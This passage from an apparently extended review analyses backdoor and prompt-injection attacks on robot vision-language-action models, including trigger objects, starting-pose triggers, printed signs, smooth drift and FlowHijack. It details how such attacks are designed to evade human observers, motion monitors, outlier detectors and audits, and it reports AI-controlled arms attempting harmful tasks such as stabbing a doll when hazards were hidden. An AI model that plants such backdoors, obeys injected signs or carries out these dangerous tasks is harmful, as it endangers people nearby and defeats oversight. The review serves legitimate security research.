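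An empty circle can therefore mean that people would notice the attack, or that nobody has tried it on a physical robot. Four of the seven attacks also have an empty circle in the column for physical attacks, so their mark for stealth may add no information, since testing an attack only in simulation does not show that people would notice it. One of the adversarial attacks has a filled circle in that column, so the remark about digital attacks does not explain its empty circle for stealth.

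*State Backdoor* contains a similar table but reaches the opposite verdict on TrojanRobot. Under "Trigger Stealthiness", it gives TrojanRobot and BadVLA crosses and its own attack the only tick, on the grounds that the other two rely on visible objects that people or monitoring systems could easily notice. *State Backdoor* requires that nothing be added to the scene, whereas TrojanRobot requires only that the added object be a common one.

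Both standards are reasonable, and an attack can meet one and fail the other. But each paper uses the standard that favors its own attack, and the marks in its table aren't based on any measurement. A more useful criterion would specify an observer and a scene, and give the rate at which the observer notices the object. For example, researchers could ask people who know the workplace to pick out anything in the scene that doesn't belong, and compare how often they pick the CD with how often they pick a harmless stapler.

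### The arm's starting pose

*State Backdoor* uses a robot arm's starting pose as the trigger, so there is no object for anyone to find. It tests the attack on an SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm. The tasks were to put a block in a bin, open a drawer, press a button, insert a peg and push a tennis ball. Across five models, the backdoored versions completed nearly as many tasks as untampered ones when the arm started normally, but failed at least about 90% of the time when it started in the trigger pose.

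Some of those failures would have happened anyway, since one backdoored model failed 21% of the block tasks even from a normal start. *State Backdoor* also reports 100 trials per task but gives rates such as 80.4%, which 100 yes-or-no trials cannot produce. The rates may be averages over repeated sets of trials. This uncertainty makes small differences between the models hard to interpret.

*State Backdoor* also tested TrojanRobot and BadVLA on the same arm. TrojanRobot caused failures in 36 to 71% of trials and BadVLA in 54 to 76%, depending on the task and model. In the LIBERO simulations, all three attacks had mostly similar rates. The paper attributes the difference between the arm and simulation results to changes in lighting and viewpoint, which alter how an object looks but not the arm's joint readings. If so, simulations with steady lighting overstate the reliability of attacks that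 depend on a visible object. However, these are tests of methods that compete with the paper's own, and TrojanRobot was designed for a robot made of separate modules.

The experiment represents stealth as a penalty on the size of the change in the arm's pose, measured as the sum of the squared changes in its six joint angles. In the example pictures, the arm looks unnatural without the penalty and less unnatural with it.

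The sum is a poor guide to what a person would see, because it treats all joints alike. A five-degree turn gets the same score at the base of an arm as at the wrist. At the base, it moves a gripper 30 centimetres from the joint by 2.6 centimetres, while at the wrist it moves a gripper tip 8 centimetres from the joint by only 0.7 centimetres.

A change that people would overlook may still be obvious in the robot's own records, because the robot measures its joint angles. Suppose a joint's starting angle normally varies with a standard deviation of half a degree. By the earlier formula for two bell curves, a shift of five degrees adds 50 nats of evidence per episode, far above the minimum of 2.65 nats needed for error rates of 5%. If careless handling normally raises that standard deviation to five degrees, the same shift adds only half a nat per episode, and the owner would need at least six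 episodes to reach the minimum. A penalty based only on the size of the shift ignores this normal variation.

*State Backdoor* assumes that the attacker is a maintenance technician with a legitimate reason to set the arm's joints. This makes the attack more believable, but it also means that the person best placed to notice an odd pose is the attacker. Stealth therefore depends on whether another technician or an operator would notice the pose, and pictures chosen by the researchers can't show this.

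### Altered instructions and printed signs

SABER changes the robot's instruction but not the scene. Wu and colleagues built an automated attacker that makes a limited number of what they describe as small, plausible edits. In LIBERO, the edits reduced task success by 20.6%, lengthened the robots' action sequences by 55% and raised violations of task constraints by 33%. The attacker changed 54.7% fewer characters than comparison attacks based on GPT models.

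The 54.7% reduction is the main number offered for stealth, and it compares one attack with another. If the comparison attack changed 20 characters, this one would change about 9. The instruction "put the black bowl on the plate" has 31 characters with spaces, so 9 changes would still affect more than a quarter of the text.

Counting characters also misses how people read. The examples below are altered versions of that instruction.

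| Altered instruction | Characters changed | What a reader would probably think |
|---|---|---|
| put the blck bowl on the plate | 1 | A typing mistake |
| put the black bowl by the plate | 2 | A normal instruction, with a different meaning |
| please put the black bowl carefully on the plate | 17 | A normal instruction, with the same meaning |

The longest edit is probably the least suspicious. Changing "on" to "by" is a short, fluent edit, but a robot that then puts the bowl beside the plate is following the instruction. To show that an input misled a model, researchers need edits that preserve the meaning for a human reader. To show stealth, they also need to know who reads the altered text. A person who typed the original may never reread it, but an investigator with both versions would see the change immediately.

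An attacker who uses printed signs needs no access to the robot's software or to the user's instructions. Many newer robots rely on vision-language models, which process images together with text and can read writing in the camera's view. The Singapore researchers tested whether such models would follow what they read even when it conflicted with the operator's order. According to Arab48, they tried ordinary notices, signs that redefined the task, signs that claimed to come from someone in authority, and signs that directly contradicted the original instruction. They used one model from OpenAI, one from Google and an open-weight model from Alibaba.

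Some models were easier to fool than others. Some of the signs that claimed authority or contained a direct contradiction had high success rates, but a passer-by would also be most likely to question those signs. Anyone who reads a sign telling a robot to disregard its operator can see its purpose, whereas a notice about wet floors is easy to ignore.

A sign can still go unnoticed, because workplaces are full of paper that nobody reads. But unlike the mug, the sign has something suspicious to find if anyone looks closely. A cleaner or a new employee could discover it on any day, and it would then be useful evidence of an attack.

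### Triggers that turn up by accident

A trigger object that looks natural on a table does not look suspicious because people normally put such objects there. For the same reason, someone with no intention of attacking can put one there and activate the backdoor at the wrong time.

Suppose a red mug triggers a backdoor that causes a failure in 92% of runs with the mug present. The consequences depend on how often people happen to leave such a mug near the robot.

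| Runs with a mug by chance | Chance that 100 test runs include at least one | Accidental failures in 10,000 working runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | over 99.9% | 920 |
| 1 in 50 | 87% | 184 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 9 |

If the trigger is a very common mug, a tester will probably set off the backdoor, though the tester might take one failure for an ordinary mistake. A backdoor triggered by a rare mug would probably go unnoticed during testing, but people would be more likely to ask why the mug was there. The attacker has to choose between a trigger that looks normal and one that the attacker can control.

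The clean success rate doesn't reflect this problem. A backdoored model could score 94% in tests without the mug and do considerably worse in a kitchen full of red mugs. A fairer test would use scenes from the place where the robot will work, with the objects normally found there.

Similar objects can also activate a backdoor. Wang and colleagues found that the model they used to detect their "blue block" sometimes mistook a blue bin or a blue umbrella for it. In a separate test on pictures from the arm's camera, the simpler version of their extra model gave the wrong answer for 15% of pictures without the trigger, and the answer the attacker wanted for only 31% of pictures with it. Some of the errors on pictures without the trigger may not have been accidental activations, but such an imprecise model would make it hard for an attacker to control when the backdoor takes effect.

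Even a model that hasn't been tampered with can react to something nobody designed as an attack. When Fu and colleagues replaced their specially made patch with an ordinary image of a robot arm, one version of OpenVLA failed 66% of episodes, up from 16% with nothing added. The effect was much weaker on most other models. A poster or product label showing a robot arm could conceivably have a similar effect, although the experiment took place only in simulation.

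Accidental triggers make failures harder to investigate. If a blue umbrella sets off a backdoor, the operator will find no attacker nearby and no suspicious object. Repeated failures near blue objects would suggest a pattern but wouldn't show whether someone had planted it or the model had learned it from its data.

### A hazard hidden from the model

In all of these attacks, the attacker wants people to overlook the input. Robocurve, an American company that tests robot safety, studied the reverse case, in which the danger is plain to people but hidden from the model. Its experiment, RoboSpoof, came out in November 2026. Arab48 reports that five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each controlled two robot arms and saw the scene through three low-resolution cameras.

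The researchers gave the models five dangerous tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing two hazardous chemicals and pouring a drink that was really bleach. Each model attempted each task 12 times with the original images, 12 with blurred ones and 12 with images edited to hide the hazard. The edits replaced the doll with an apple, the toaster with a cooking pot and the chemical labels with labels for ordinary drinks.

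ASCII.jp's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする* (2026) gives the number of trials in which the models tried to carry out the dangerous task:

| Images the model received | Unsafe attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Edited | 291 of 300 | 97% |

A person beside the robot would see a knife moving towards a doll in all three conditions. The model with the edited images received an instruction to stab something on the table, and the images showed an apple, so it had little reason to refuse. An operator in another room would also see an apple if the video was edited before it reached their screen, but would see the doll if the screen showed the camera's original video.

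Most of the increase appeared without any disguise, as blurring alone added 182 unsafe attempts and editing added 28 more. The blur imitated a camera lens that gives an unclear picture, which can happen without an attacker. An operator might notice the blur but would have no reason to think it made the model more likely to follow a dangerous instruction.

The researchers controlled both the instruction and the images, so an outsider would need access to both to reproduce the full attack. The results also count attempts, whether or not they succeeded. In an earlier Robocurve experiment, RoboHarm, GPT-6 Astra completed 60 of the 97 harmful tasks it attempted and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*.

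RoboHarm also shows that the 27% figure for original images does not apply to dangerous tasks in general. Its cameras showed the hazards as they were. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a doll, but the two models attempted 158 of 160 trials on the other four tasks, which included putting a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. Hiding the hazards could hardly have raised the number of attempts. Only the doll task had a human-like target and an instruction that named a violent act, so the results don't show which of the two led to the refusals. Tom's Hardware quotes a refusal in which the model objected to having a real robot "perform a stabbing motion".

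## Experiments on robot behaviour, from obvious misbehaviour to near-misses

In some experiments, triggering the backdoor makes the robot arm misbehave in ways that are obvious to anyone watching, such as dropping what it is holding or starting a task nobody asked for. In others, the arm approaches its target smoothly but misses, and the researchers argue that people and monitors would take this for normal movement. Researchers have measured in detail how often such attacks work, but have hardly tested whether anyone would notice them.

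### Misbehaviour in plain view

In MuTRAP, a 2026 attack by researchers at Binghamton University, a two-letter trigger makes a robot "cut" a model hand instead of an apple. People could easily overlook the trigger, but they would probably notice a robot starting to cut at a hand. An onlooker who knew the task could see the mistake earlier, as soon as the arm headed for the hand, and might still have time to press the stop button.

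An attack that makes a robot drop an object can be obvious to people nearby and still happen too fast for them to stop it. *DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the gripper attack that *AttackVLA* tests under its earlier name, TabVLA. In simulation, the trigger appeared when the robot had lifted an object off the table, and the attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 50 milliseconds. With a visual trigger, it did so in about 99% of episodes, after 7 to 9 milliseconds on average. An object that falls 10 centimetres reaches the table in 0.14 seconds, while people need about 0.2 seconds to react to something they see.

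Those reaction times are in simulated time, which excludes the time a real computer needs to process an image. The attack was much weaker on a physical arm, where it worked in 20% of 200 trials. The trigger there was a blue cube that stayed in one place while the robot moved, so its position in the camera image kept changing. In the simulator, moving the trigger to the middle of the image cut the attack's success rate on one backdoored model from 99.5% to 0.5%.

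*DropVLA* reports a "Stealthiness" score of 98.5 to 99.2% for the visual attack. The score is the backdoored model's clean success rate divided by an untampered model's, so the dropped object doesn't affect it.

In *AttackVLA*, Li and colleagues designed BackdoorVLA, an attack that replaces the robot's task with one the attacker chose. Its targeted success rate averaged 58.4% in simulation but varied widely by model and task set. It reached 75% on OpenVLA but only 48% on π0-fast. Across the three models, it averaged 82% on the LIBERO tasks that vary the objects and 28% on LIBERO-10, a more diverse set with few demonstrations per task. On a physical arm, the attack succeeded in half of the trials, while the backdoored models completed 60% of ordinary tasks.

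How soon an onlooker could recognise this attack depends on whether they know the robot's instruction. Someone who heard the order to put a blue cup on a plate could tell as soon as the arm reached for the fried chicken, but a visitor who had not heard it would see a robot clearing away food. The movement should look normal, because in the simulated tests the attacker's sequences came from the same collection of recorded demonstrations as the normal ones. A monitor that checked only how smoothly the arm moved would probably miss the attack, but one that compared the action with the instruction could catch it at the first grasp.

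The trigger combined an object in the scene with the word "magic", set between asterisks, in the instruction. The word alone averaged 67% success, compared with 46% for the object alone, and also worked better than the two together. The most effective trigger was therefore one that anyone reading the instruction would find odd. Screening the instructions for triggers with a language model reduced the combined attack's success on OpenVLA only from 75% to 55%.

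The attacker in BadVLA does not choose what the robot arm will do when the trigger appears. The attacker alters the part of the model that processes images and then trains the rest on normal data only, so the part that produces movements never encounters the altered representations in training. With the trigger present, the backdoored OpenVLA models completed at most 5% of the tasks in any test.

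It is less clear how the arm looks while it fails. The main text of *BadVLA* describes paths that begin normally and gradually go wrong, "without immediate or abrupt anomalies", but an appendix with more examples describes "unnecessary detours and irregular motion patterns". An onlooker might notice nothing until the gripper missed the object if the first description is typical, but could tell while the arm was still moving if the second is. The paper's only evidence on this point is a set of plotted paths, with no measurements of speed or smoothness.

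Li and colleagues point out that when an attack aims only to make a robot fail, its effect is also hard to separate from the robot's own mistakes. On their physical arm, a printed adversarial patch led to failure in 42.5% of trials, and in one example the arm crashed into a rubbish can. But their backdoored models failed 40% of ordinary tasks on the same arm with no trigger present. An untampered model may well fail less often, but some of the failures with the patch were probably the robot's own mistakes.

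### Velocity, acceleration and jerk

Engineers describe movement using velocity, the rate at which position changes; acceleration, the rate at which velocity changes; and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A passenger in a lift feels acceleration as extra weight and jerk as the jolt when the lift starts. A monitor can calculate all three from a robot's recorded positions by comparing each value with the one before.

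Suppose an arm takes 20 steps per second and an attack pushes it 5 centimetres to the side over 50 steps. A sudden attack adds 1 millimetre to every step. A gradual attack starts at zero, rises to 2 millimetres per step halfway through, and falls back to zero. The table gives the largest amounts each attack would add to the arm's normal movement.

| Measure | Sudden offset | Gradual offset |
|---|---|---|
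| Final displacement | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| Extra velocity | 2 cm/s | 4 cm/s |
| Extra acceleration | 40 cm/s² | 3.2 cm/s² |
| Extra jerk | 800 cm/s³ | 128 cm/s³ |

The gradual offset reaches twice the speed of the sudden one, but has less than a tenth of its acceleration and about a sixth of its jerk. A monitor that looks for jolts is therefore more likely to catch the sudden offset. A monitor that compares the arm's final position with the correct one would detect both equally easily.

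Either offset may look normal. If the arm's normal movement often involves a jerk of 1,000 cm/s³, for example because it starts and stops between action chunks, even the sudden offset could go unnoticed. The arm's motors also cannot change speed instantly, which smooths any abrupt command. Testing whether an attack looks normal therefore requires measuring the particular robot's normal movement, including its ordinary jolts.

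### Fifty steps without a new image

The 5 centimetres in this example is the sum of many small errors. Most VLAs issue relative commands, such as "move 3 millimetres left of where the hand is now". Each command starts from wherever the last one left the hand, so 50 errors of 1 millimetre in the same direction leave it 5 centimetres off. If each error is to the left or right at random, most of them cancel out and the typical total is about 7 millimetres, the square root of 50. This is why a robot can tolerate a lot of ordinary noise but not a small constant bias. With absolute commands, which give the position to move to, an error of 1 millimetre in each would leave the hand only 1 millimetre off.

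New images normally keep the accumulated error small. If a sound model received a new image every 10 steps and fully corrected the error each time, the hand would never be more than 1 centimetre off. With a chunk of 50 steps, the gripper may close before the next image arrives.

Some robots smooth their movement by averaging several overlapping predictions. Xu and colleagues point out in *SILENT DRIFT* that this does not help against a slow drift. Averaging 16 predictions with independent random errors reduces the typical error to a quarter of its size, but a drift that is nearly the same in all 16 remains in the average.

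Their explanation treats the lack of new images as the main weakness, but one of their experiments shows the limits of that explanation. When they reduced the chunk to a single step, so that the model received a new image before every movement, the attack success rate fell but was still 56.1%. This is probably because new images help correct accumulated errors only if the model interpreting them is sound, and this model was compromised. With the trigger still in view, it could add the same bias at every step.

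### SilentDrift

In SilentDrift, the attack in that paper, the compromised model starts to add an error when the trigger appears during the arm's final approach, and the error grows smoothly from zero. Xu and colleagues tested the attack on two VLAs in the LIBERO simulator. On VLA-Adapter, a small model, they report an ASR of 93.2% and a clean success rate of 95.3%, compared with 96.6% for the untampered model. The results for the larger π0 were similar. They calculate ASR as the drop in success rate as a fraction of the clean success rate, so both backdoored models completed only 6 or 7% of the tasks with the trigger present.

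These figures measure only whether the robot failed. The paper also compares a sudden offset with two smoother ones and finds that all three cause failure about equally often, so an attacker loses little by making the drift smooth. Because the comparison doesn't include a monitor or an observer, it doesn't show whether the smoother offsets are harder to detect.

The paper claims that the drift is "visually indistinguishable to human evaluators", but it contains no study in which people judged the robot's movements. Its evidence is a series of video frames from one task, the bowl and the plate, next to a plot of the normal and altered paths. Still frames don't show the motion that a person in the room would see. A table on the last page of the appendix gives SilentDrift ticks for "Human Replay" and "Kinematic Sensor", and gives BadVLA, TabVLA and a third backdoor crosses. The surrounding text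 calls this a rigorous detection protocol but doesn't give the number of viewers, the sensor thresholds, or any detection or false alarm rates.

Xu and colleagues also don't test their claim that earlier attacks are easy to catch. They write that standard filters for robot motion would flag the jolts in those attacks, citing a textbook on trajectory planning, but they don't run such a filter on any of the attacks, including their own. They define a stealthy drift as one whose velocity, acceleration and jerk stay below certain limits, but give no values for those limits.

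The size of the drift is another reason for doubt. The paper's example of a "near-miss" is a deviation of 5 centimetres, but the drift in its experiments has a magnitude of 0.3 metres. If this is how far the hand strays from its normal path, the movement might be smooth enough to pass a jerk monitor, but a person would surely notice the robot missing the bowl by 30 centimetres.

The argument that the drift is smooth is also incomplete. Xu and colleagues prove that the curve they use to build up the error is flat at both ends. However, they add this curve to the movement commands, each of which is a change in position. The curve therefore sets the drift's velocity, and the extra velocity peaks as the attack ends. If the arm in an altered demonstration is still moving at that point, the extra velocity disappears in one step. The end of the attack might therefore be easier for a jerk monitor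 to detect than the beginning. The paper doesn't report the trained robot's acceleration or jerk, so it's unknown whether the robot reproduces this jolt.

The default trigger is also noticeable to anyone watching the camera feed. It is an opaque red dot that the researchers draw onto the camera image, so a bystander would not see it, but an operator could see it appear on the feed just before the robot failed. Making the dot mostly transparent lowered the ASR on one group of tasks from 95.6% to 86.7%. The dot also has to appear at the right point in the approach, so the attacker needs to track the arm's position and alter the camera images while the robot is working.

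### FlowHijack and triggers that fit the scene

An, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *FlowHijack*, also try to make a failing robot move normally, and their triggers are less conspicuous. They attack π0, a model that produces movements by flow matching. It starts each action chunk as random numbers and corrects them repeatedly until they form a usable movement. The backdoor redirects the early corrections when the trigger is present.

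The attack has two variants. In the locked-pose variant, the arm moves to a fixed pose and stays there, regardless of the instruction. In the offset variant, the arm makes its usual movement with a small constant error added, so the hand arrives in slightly the wrong place.

An and colleagues compared a white block pasted into the camera image with two kinds of contextual trigger: an object in a particular state, such as an upside-down cup, and something in the background, such as a potted plant. They also adapted BadVLA to π0. The table gives each attack's success rate (ASR), averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks.

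| Trigger | BadVLA, adapted | Locked pose | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| White block | 99% | 96% | 92% |
| Object in a particular state | 39% | 76% | 82% |
| Something in the background | 41% | 89% | 89% |

All three attacks work well with the white block. Contextual triggers make both variants of FlowHijack less reliable on average, and success rates vary considerably between groups of tasks, from 58 to 100%. An attacker who wants the trigger to fit the scene must therefore accept more failed attacks, though only moderately more with FlowHijack.

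The adapted BadVLA does much worse. An and colleagues suggest this is because it has to push the model's representations of scenes with and without the trigger far apart, while a good image model represents an upright cup and an upside-down one almost identically. The explanation is plausible, but they tested a competing method on a model it was not designed for. In *BadVLA* itself, a red mug worked almost as well as a block of pixels as a trigger, though adding a mug changes a scene more than turning one upside down.

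A trigger that depends on an object's state should go off by accident less often than one that depends on the object alone. The ASR was 100% when the cup was upside down and close to 10% when it stood upright or lay on its side. The trigger could still go off by accident, since people leave cups upside down to dry. An attacker could hide such a trigger among objects that belong in the room. An and colleagues describe their triggers as exceptionally difficult for people to detect, but they didn't test this with people.

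The results in *FlowHijack* and *SILENT DRIFT* are not directly comparable, because FlowHijack's ASR is the share of tasks that fail with the trigger present. On LIBERO-10 with the cup, the offset variant has a clean success rate of 82.8% and an ASR of 64.4%, so 35.6% of tasks still succeed with the trigger present. SilentDrift's formula would give the same result an ASR of 57%. The two definitions nearly agree when the clean success rate is close to 100%.

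FlowHijack's definition of ASR doesn't fit all of the paper's results. An and colleagues report an ASR of 0% for a control model trained without the part of the training that implants the backdoor. Under that definition, 0% would mean that the model never failed on LIBERO-10 with the trigger present, although it failed 15.6% of the same tasks without the trigger. An and colleagues may have left ordinary failures out of the count.

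### Does the motion look normal?

To make the attacked robot move normally, An and colleagues add a motion-matching term to the training. It penalises the model if its corrections with the trigger differ in size from its corrections without it, but ignores their direction. The robot's speed can therefore look normal while its hand goes to the wrong place. For example, moving the hand 3 centimetres forward and 4 to the left covers the same distance as moving it 4 forward and 3 to the left, but the two movements end 1.4 centimetres apart.

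Removing the term barely changed how often the attack worked:

| LIBERO tasks | ASR with motion matching | ASR without it |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Goal | 100% | 100% |
| Object | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| Spatial | 100% | 100% |

Another table in the paper gives 91.1% instead of 100% for what appears to be the same attack on the Spatial tasks, so the difference there could be larger. Still, the robot fails about as often whether its motion is jerky or smooth. A high ASR is therefore no evidence that the motion looks normal, and behavioural stealth has to be shown with other measurements.

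An and colleagues' main evidence is a plot of the corrections that the model makes in normal and attacked runs, reduced to a few dimensions and drawn as points. The attacked points form a separate cloud without motion matching but overlap with the normal points when it is used, so motion matching has some effect. But points that overlap in a plot of this kind can still differ in the original data. The points also represent the model's internal calculations, which a bystander or an ordinary motion monitor wouldn't observe. The paper doesn't measure the overlap or report how often a detector could tell the two kinds of run apart.

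A second plot is closer to what an observer would see. It shows the speed of the robot's hand as it puts a bowl on a plate. In the normal run, the speed rises and falls smoothly. In the attack without motion matching, it swings up and down and peaks at about three times the normal maximum. With motion matching, the curve stays close to the normal one. The plot covers one task, with one curve for each condition, so we can't tell how much normal runs vary. The scale must also be wrong, because the normal run peaks at 6 to 7 metres per second and the run without motion matching exceeds 20, which is implausibly fast for a tabletop arm, though the shapes of the curves may still be right.

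*FlowHijack* runs only one detection test on the robot's motion, which rejects a run if the hand finishes more than a set distance from the target. The table gives the share of runs in which the attack succeeded and the test did not reject the run.

| Largest distance allowed | Locked pose | Offset |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 100% | 100% |
| 1 m | 82.2% | 91.1% |
| 0.5 m | 51.1% | 86.7% |
| 0.1 m | 17.8% | 82.2% |

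The strictest check stops most of the locked-pose attacks but fewer than a fifth of the offset attacks, and it lowers the success rate of normal runs by less than one percentage point. Every figure in the table corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 45, which suggests that the samples were small. With 45 runs, the true share of attacks that get past the strictest check could plausibly be between 9 and 31% for the locked pose and between 69 and 91% for the offset. The difference between the variants is therefore larger than chance would explain.

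The experiment shows less about stealth. A check that allows an error of 10 centimetres cannot catch a hand that misses by 5, and An and colleagues didn't try a stricter one. Some of the offset attacks also weren't subtle. If the check removed only the runs it was meant to remove, about 13% of the offset attacks ended with the hand more than half a metre from the target, and 9% ended with it more than a metre away.

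The check also monitors the robot's hand rather than the object. Every attack counted as successful in the table is a failed task, so a sensor that reliably detected whether the bowl was on the plate would flag all of them, however smooth the motion. It would also flag the robot's ordinary failures, and the owner would still have to work out which failures were attacks.

An and colleagues conclude that the attack bypasses kinematic detectors, which monitor how the robot moves, but they did not run a detector based on speed, acceleration or jerk. Their results support the narrower claim that motion matching removed the wild swings in speed from the example they plotted, and that a coarse check of the hand's final position misses most offset attacks.

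### A visible miss

FlowHijack's experiments on a physical arm show how a smooth failure looks to an observer. In one task, the robot must put an ink bottle on a sheet of paper, and the trigger is a white bag in the background. When the bag is present, the hand drifts off course, hovers some way from the bottle and fails to grasp it. In another task, a lid on a nearby cup makes the arm stop short of the rim of a bowl, and the gripper closes on nothing. The paper reports that such failures were consistent but gives no success rates for the physical arm.

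Anyone watching would notice a gripper that closes on nothing. If the robot moves smoothly, they may realise that the task is going wrong only in the last second or so, rather than at the start of the movement, but they will still see it fail. To avoid suspicion, the attacker needs people to take the failure for one of the robot's ordinary misses, so it has to resemble them.

Neither *SILENT DRIFT* nor *FlowHijack* tests that condition. Both compare attacked movements with normal, successful ones, but an operator who has just seen a miss will compare it with the robot's earlier misses. Suppose that 30% of a robot's ordinary failures are smooth near-misses, 40% are attempts to pick up the wrong object and 30% are drops. Suppose also that under attack, 95% of its failures are smooth near-misses and the rest are split evenly between the other two kinds. Each failure provides 0.96 nat of evidence,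 so by the bound given earlier, an observer would need at least 3 failures to distinguish the two cases with error rates of 5%. If the ordinary failures were 80% smooth near-misses and 10% each of the other two kinds, the minimum would rise to 29. An attack whose movements are smoother than the robot's usual mistakes could therefore be easier to recognise than one with clumsier movements.

The direction of the misses could also reveal the attack. Ordinary misses tend to scatter around the target, while a constant offset pushes the gripper to the same side each time. A person might not notice this in a single run, but a diagram of where the gripper closed in the last ten runs would show it clearly.

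The trigger affects how many such failures there are to compare. The white bag stays where it is, so an operator who resets and retries the task will probably see the same miss, and anyone who counts the failures has a reason to investigate. SilentDrift's red dot appears only when the attacker adds it to the image, so the attacker could spoil one attempt and let the next succeed, after which most operators would carry on working.

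People also examine a miss more closely when its consequences are worse. If the arm fails to pick up a bowl, the operator loses a few seconds. If it knocks over an open ink bottle or brings a knife down beside the chopping board, someone will probably save the video and look at the logs, even if the same robot has missed many times before.

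## Tests against software monitors and audits

A program or an auditor can look for an attack in the logs, the training data, the model's inputs and internal calculations, a written plan, the robot's movements, or the state of the room afterwards. Each check needs different access and misses different attacks.

| Evidence checked | What the checker needs | An attack it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The recorded demonstrations | A backdoor that a supplier trained in with other data |
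| Model internals | A copy of the model on the owner's own computers | Commands sent straight to the arm |
| Inputs | Camera images, joint readings and instructions | A trigger that is an ordinary object in that room |
| Task plan | A robot whose software writes out its steps before it moves | A sound plan that the arm carries out badly |
| Movements | Commands or recorded positions | A smooth movement to the wrong place |
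| Outcome | A sensor that checks the finished task | Covert data transmission during a successful task |

Researchers have tested data audits the least. In experiments on backdoors with an off switch, Syeda and Elmahallawy altered a fifth of the demonstrations. An auditor who watched 20 random demonstrations would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one altered one. If only 2% had been altered, the chance would be 33%. The auditor would still have to recognise that something was wrong, and Syeda and Elmahallawy did not test whether auditors could.

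### What a high clean success rate shows

Papers on robot backdoors often fail to separate three claims: that the compromised model still works normally, that the attack survives a defence, and that nobody detects it. A high clean success rate supports only the first, because it is measured on runs without the trigger. For example, two backdoored models could both complete 95% of ordinary tasks even if, when the trigger appears, one throws the bowl across the room and the other puts it down a centimetre from the plate.

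INFUSE, the attack in *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), targets a base model that users download and then fine-tune (train further) on their own data. It puts the backdoor in parts of the model that fine-tuning hardly changes. An owner who audited the fine-tuning data would not find the altered demonstrations, because they stay with the attacker. Zhou, Wei and colleagues nevertheless attribute "attack stealthiness" to near-normal performance without the trigger.

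After fine-tuning on clean data, the backdoored OpenVLA models still completed 95.0% of LIBERO tasks when the trigger was absent, compared with 96.4% for untampered models. A tester would need about 3,300 runs of each model for an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, and most owners have no untampered copy for comparison.

The attack success rate after fine-tuning was 95.3% on LIBERO, 91.7% in another simulator and 79.8% on a physical arm. BadVLA's rate on the same LIBERO tasks was only 31.7%. BadVLA survived further training in its own tests, so persistence probably depends on how the owner trains. An owner therefore can't rely on fine-tuning to remove the backdoor.

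The other defences that Zhou and colleagues tried are also meant to disable the backdoor. The researchers compressed the images, added noise to them, and reset up to 20% of the model's modules. At the strongest settings, the attack still succeeded 87.5 to 91.5% of the time. None of these defences raises an alarm, so the tests could not measure a detection rate or a false alarm rate.

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on INFUSE after clean fine-tuning. It flagged all 2,000 episodes with the trigger and none of the 2,000 without it. So a backdoor can leave ordinary performance intact, survive retraining and still be easy to detect. They also found that resetting modules reduced attack success more than Zhou and colleagues had found. At the same 20% setting, average attack success fell to 60%, and to 21% on one group of tasks.

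Syeda and Elmahallawy report "perfect clean-task performance", but they are referring to clean accuracy, their term for the share of trigger-free inputs for which the model does not predict the attacker's chosen movement. A robot that never moved would also score 100%, unless the attacker wanted it to stand still. Models with the two backdoors that had an off switch completed 83 to 91% of ordinary tasks, about as many as the other backdoored models in the study.

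### A backdoor that one detector misses

Those two backdoors activate only under a combination of conditions, and certain wording in the instruction keeps them inactive even when the rest of the trigger is present. Syeda and Elmahallawy put them into SmolVLA, a small VLA, using two datasets recorded on an SO-100 arm, and compared them with State Backdoor, which is triggered by the arm's starting pose. Each cell gives two results, the first for sorting cubes and the second for picking up and placing a brick.

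| Attack | ASR | Flagged by Isolation Forest | Shift in the distribution of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Backdoor | 86%; 74% | 98%; 96% | 110; 61 nats |
| Off switch, two conditions | 67%; 66% | 1%; 9% | 144; 109 nats |
| Off switch, three conditions | 71%; 63% | 3%; 18% | 144; 100 nats |

In the main result, detection fell from 96–98% to 1–18%, with attack success of 63–71%. Isolation Forest, a general method for finding outliers, repeatedly splits a set of data at random values and treats a point as unusual if a few splits separate it from the rest. Here the data were 100 predictions that the backdoored model made without the trigger. The detector received only the first movement in each chunk of 50, which is six numbers for this arm, so it could not have detected a drift that built up later in the chunk.

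Syeda and Elmahallawy set the detector to flag about 10% of normal inputs. Its detection rates of 1, 3 and 9% against the two attacks are therefore no better than its false alarm rate, and 18% is not much better.

The last column is hard to reconcile with that. It shows the KL divergence between all the model's actions with and without the trigger, and the test raises an alarm above 1 nat. By this measure, the two attacks that Isolation Forest missed differ from normal behaviour at least as much as State Backdoor does. This could happen if each attacked movement is ordinary on its own but the movements are too similar to one another.

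Some of the low detection rates may also come from inputs on which the backdoor was switched off, leaving the detector no attack to find. In the sorting task, with the two-condition backdoor active, none of the model's predictions came within 1.5 standard deviations of its normal prediction, but the paper gives the average distance between triggered and normal predictions as 1.42. If both figures use the same scale, they can't describe the same inputs, because an average can't be lower than every value in it. In a further test on OpenVLA, the paper cites a distance close to zero as confirmation that the model behaves normally when the backdoor is suppressed.

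The tests that did catch these attacks rely on information that a robot's owner would lack. The distribution test compares 100 inputs known to contain the trigger with 100 known not to. Another test replays a triggered input and checks whether the robot makes the attacker's chosen movement again, which requires knowing what that movement is. An owner would have only a mixed log, with perhaps a few attacked episodes among thousands of normal ones, where the shift in the distribution would be much harder to see.

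The attacks were weaker on OpenVLA, where they succeeded in 24 to 50% of the sampled moments and changed the model's actions too little for the distribution test to detect. No backdoored model controlled a physical arm in this work, and Syeda and Elmahallawy scripted the arm's detour in the waste-sorting demonstration themselves.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a monitor much better than the one in the first red mug example would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were as rare as they were there. Suppose it catches 95% of attacks with a false alarm rate of 1%, and someone attacks the robot in 1 of every 1,000 episodes. The table shows the expected results over 100,000 episodes.

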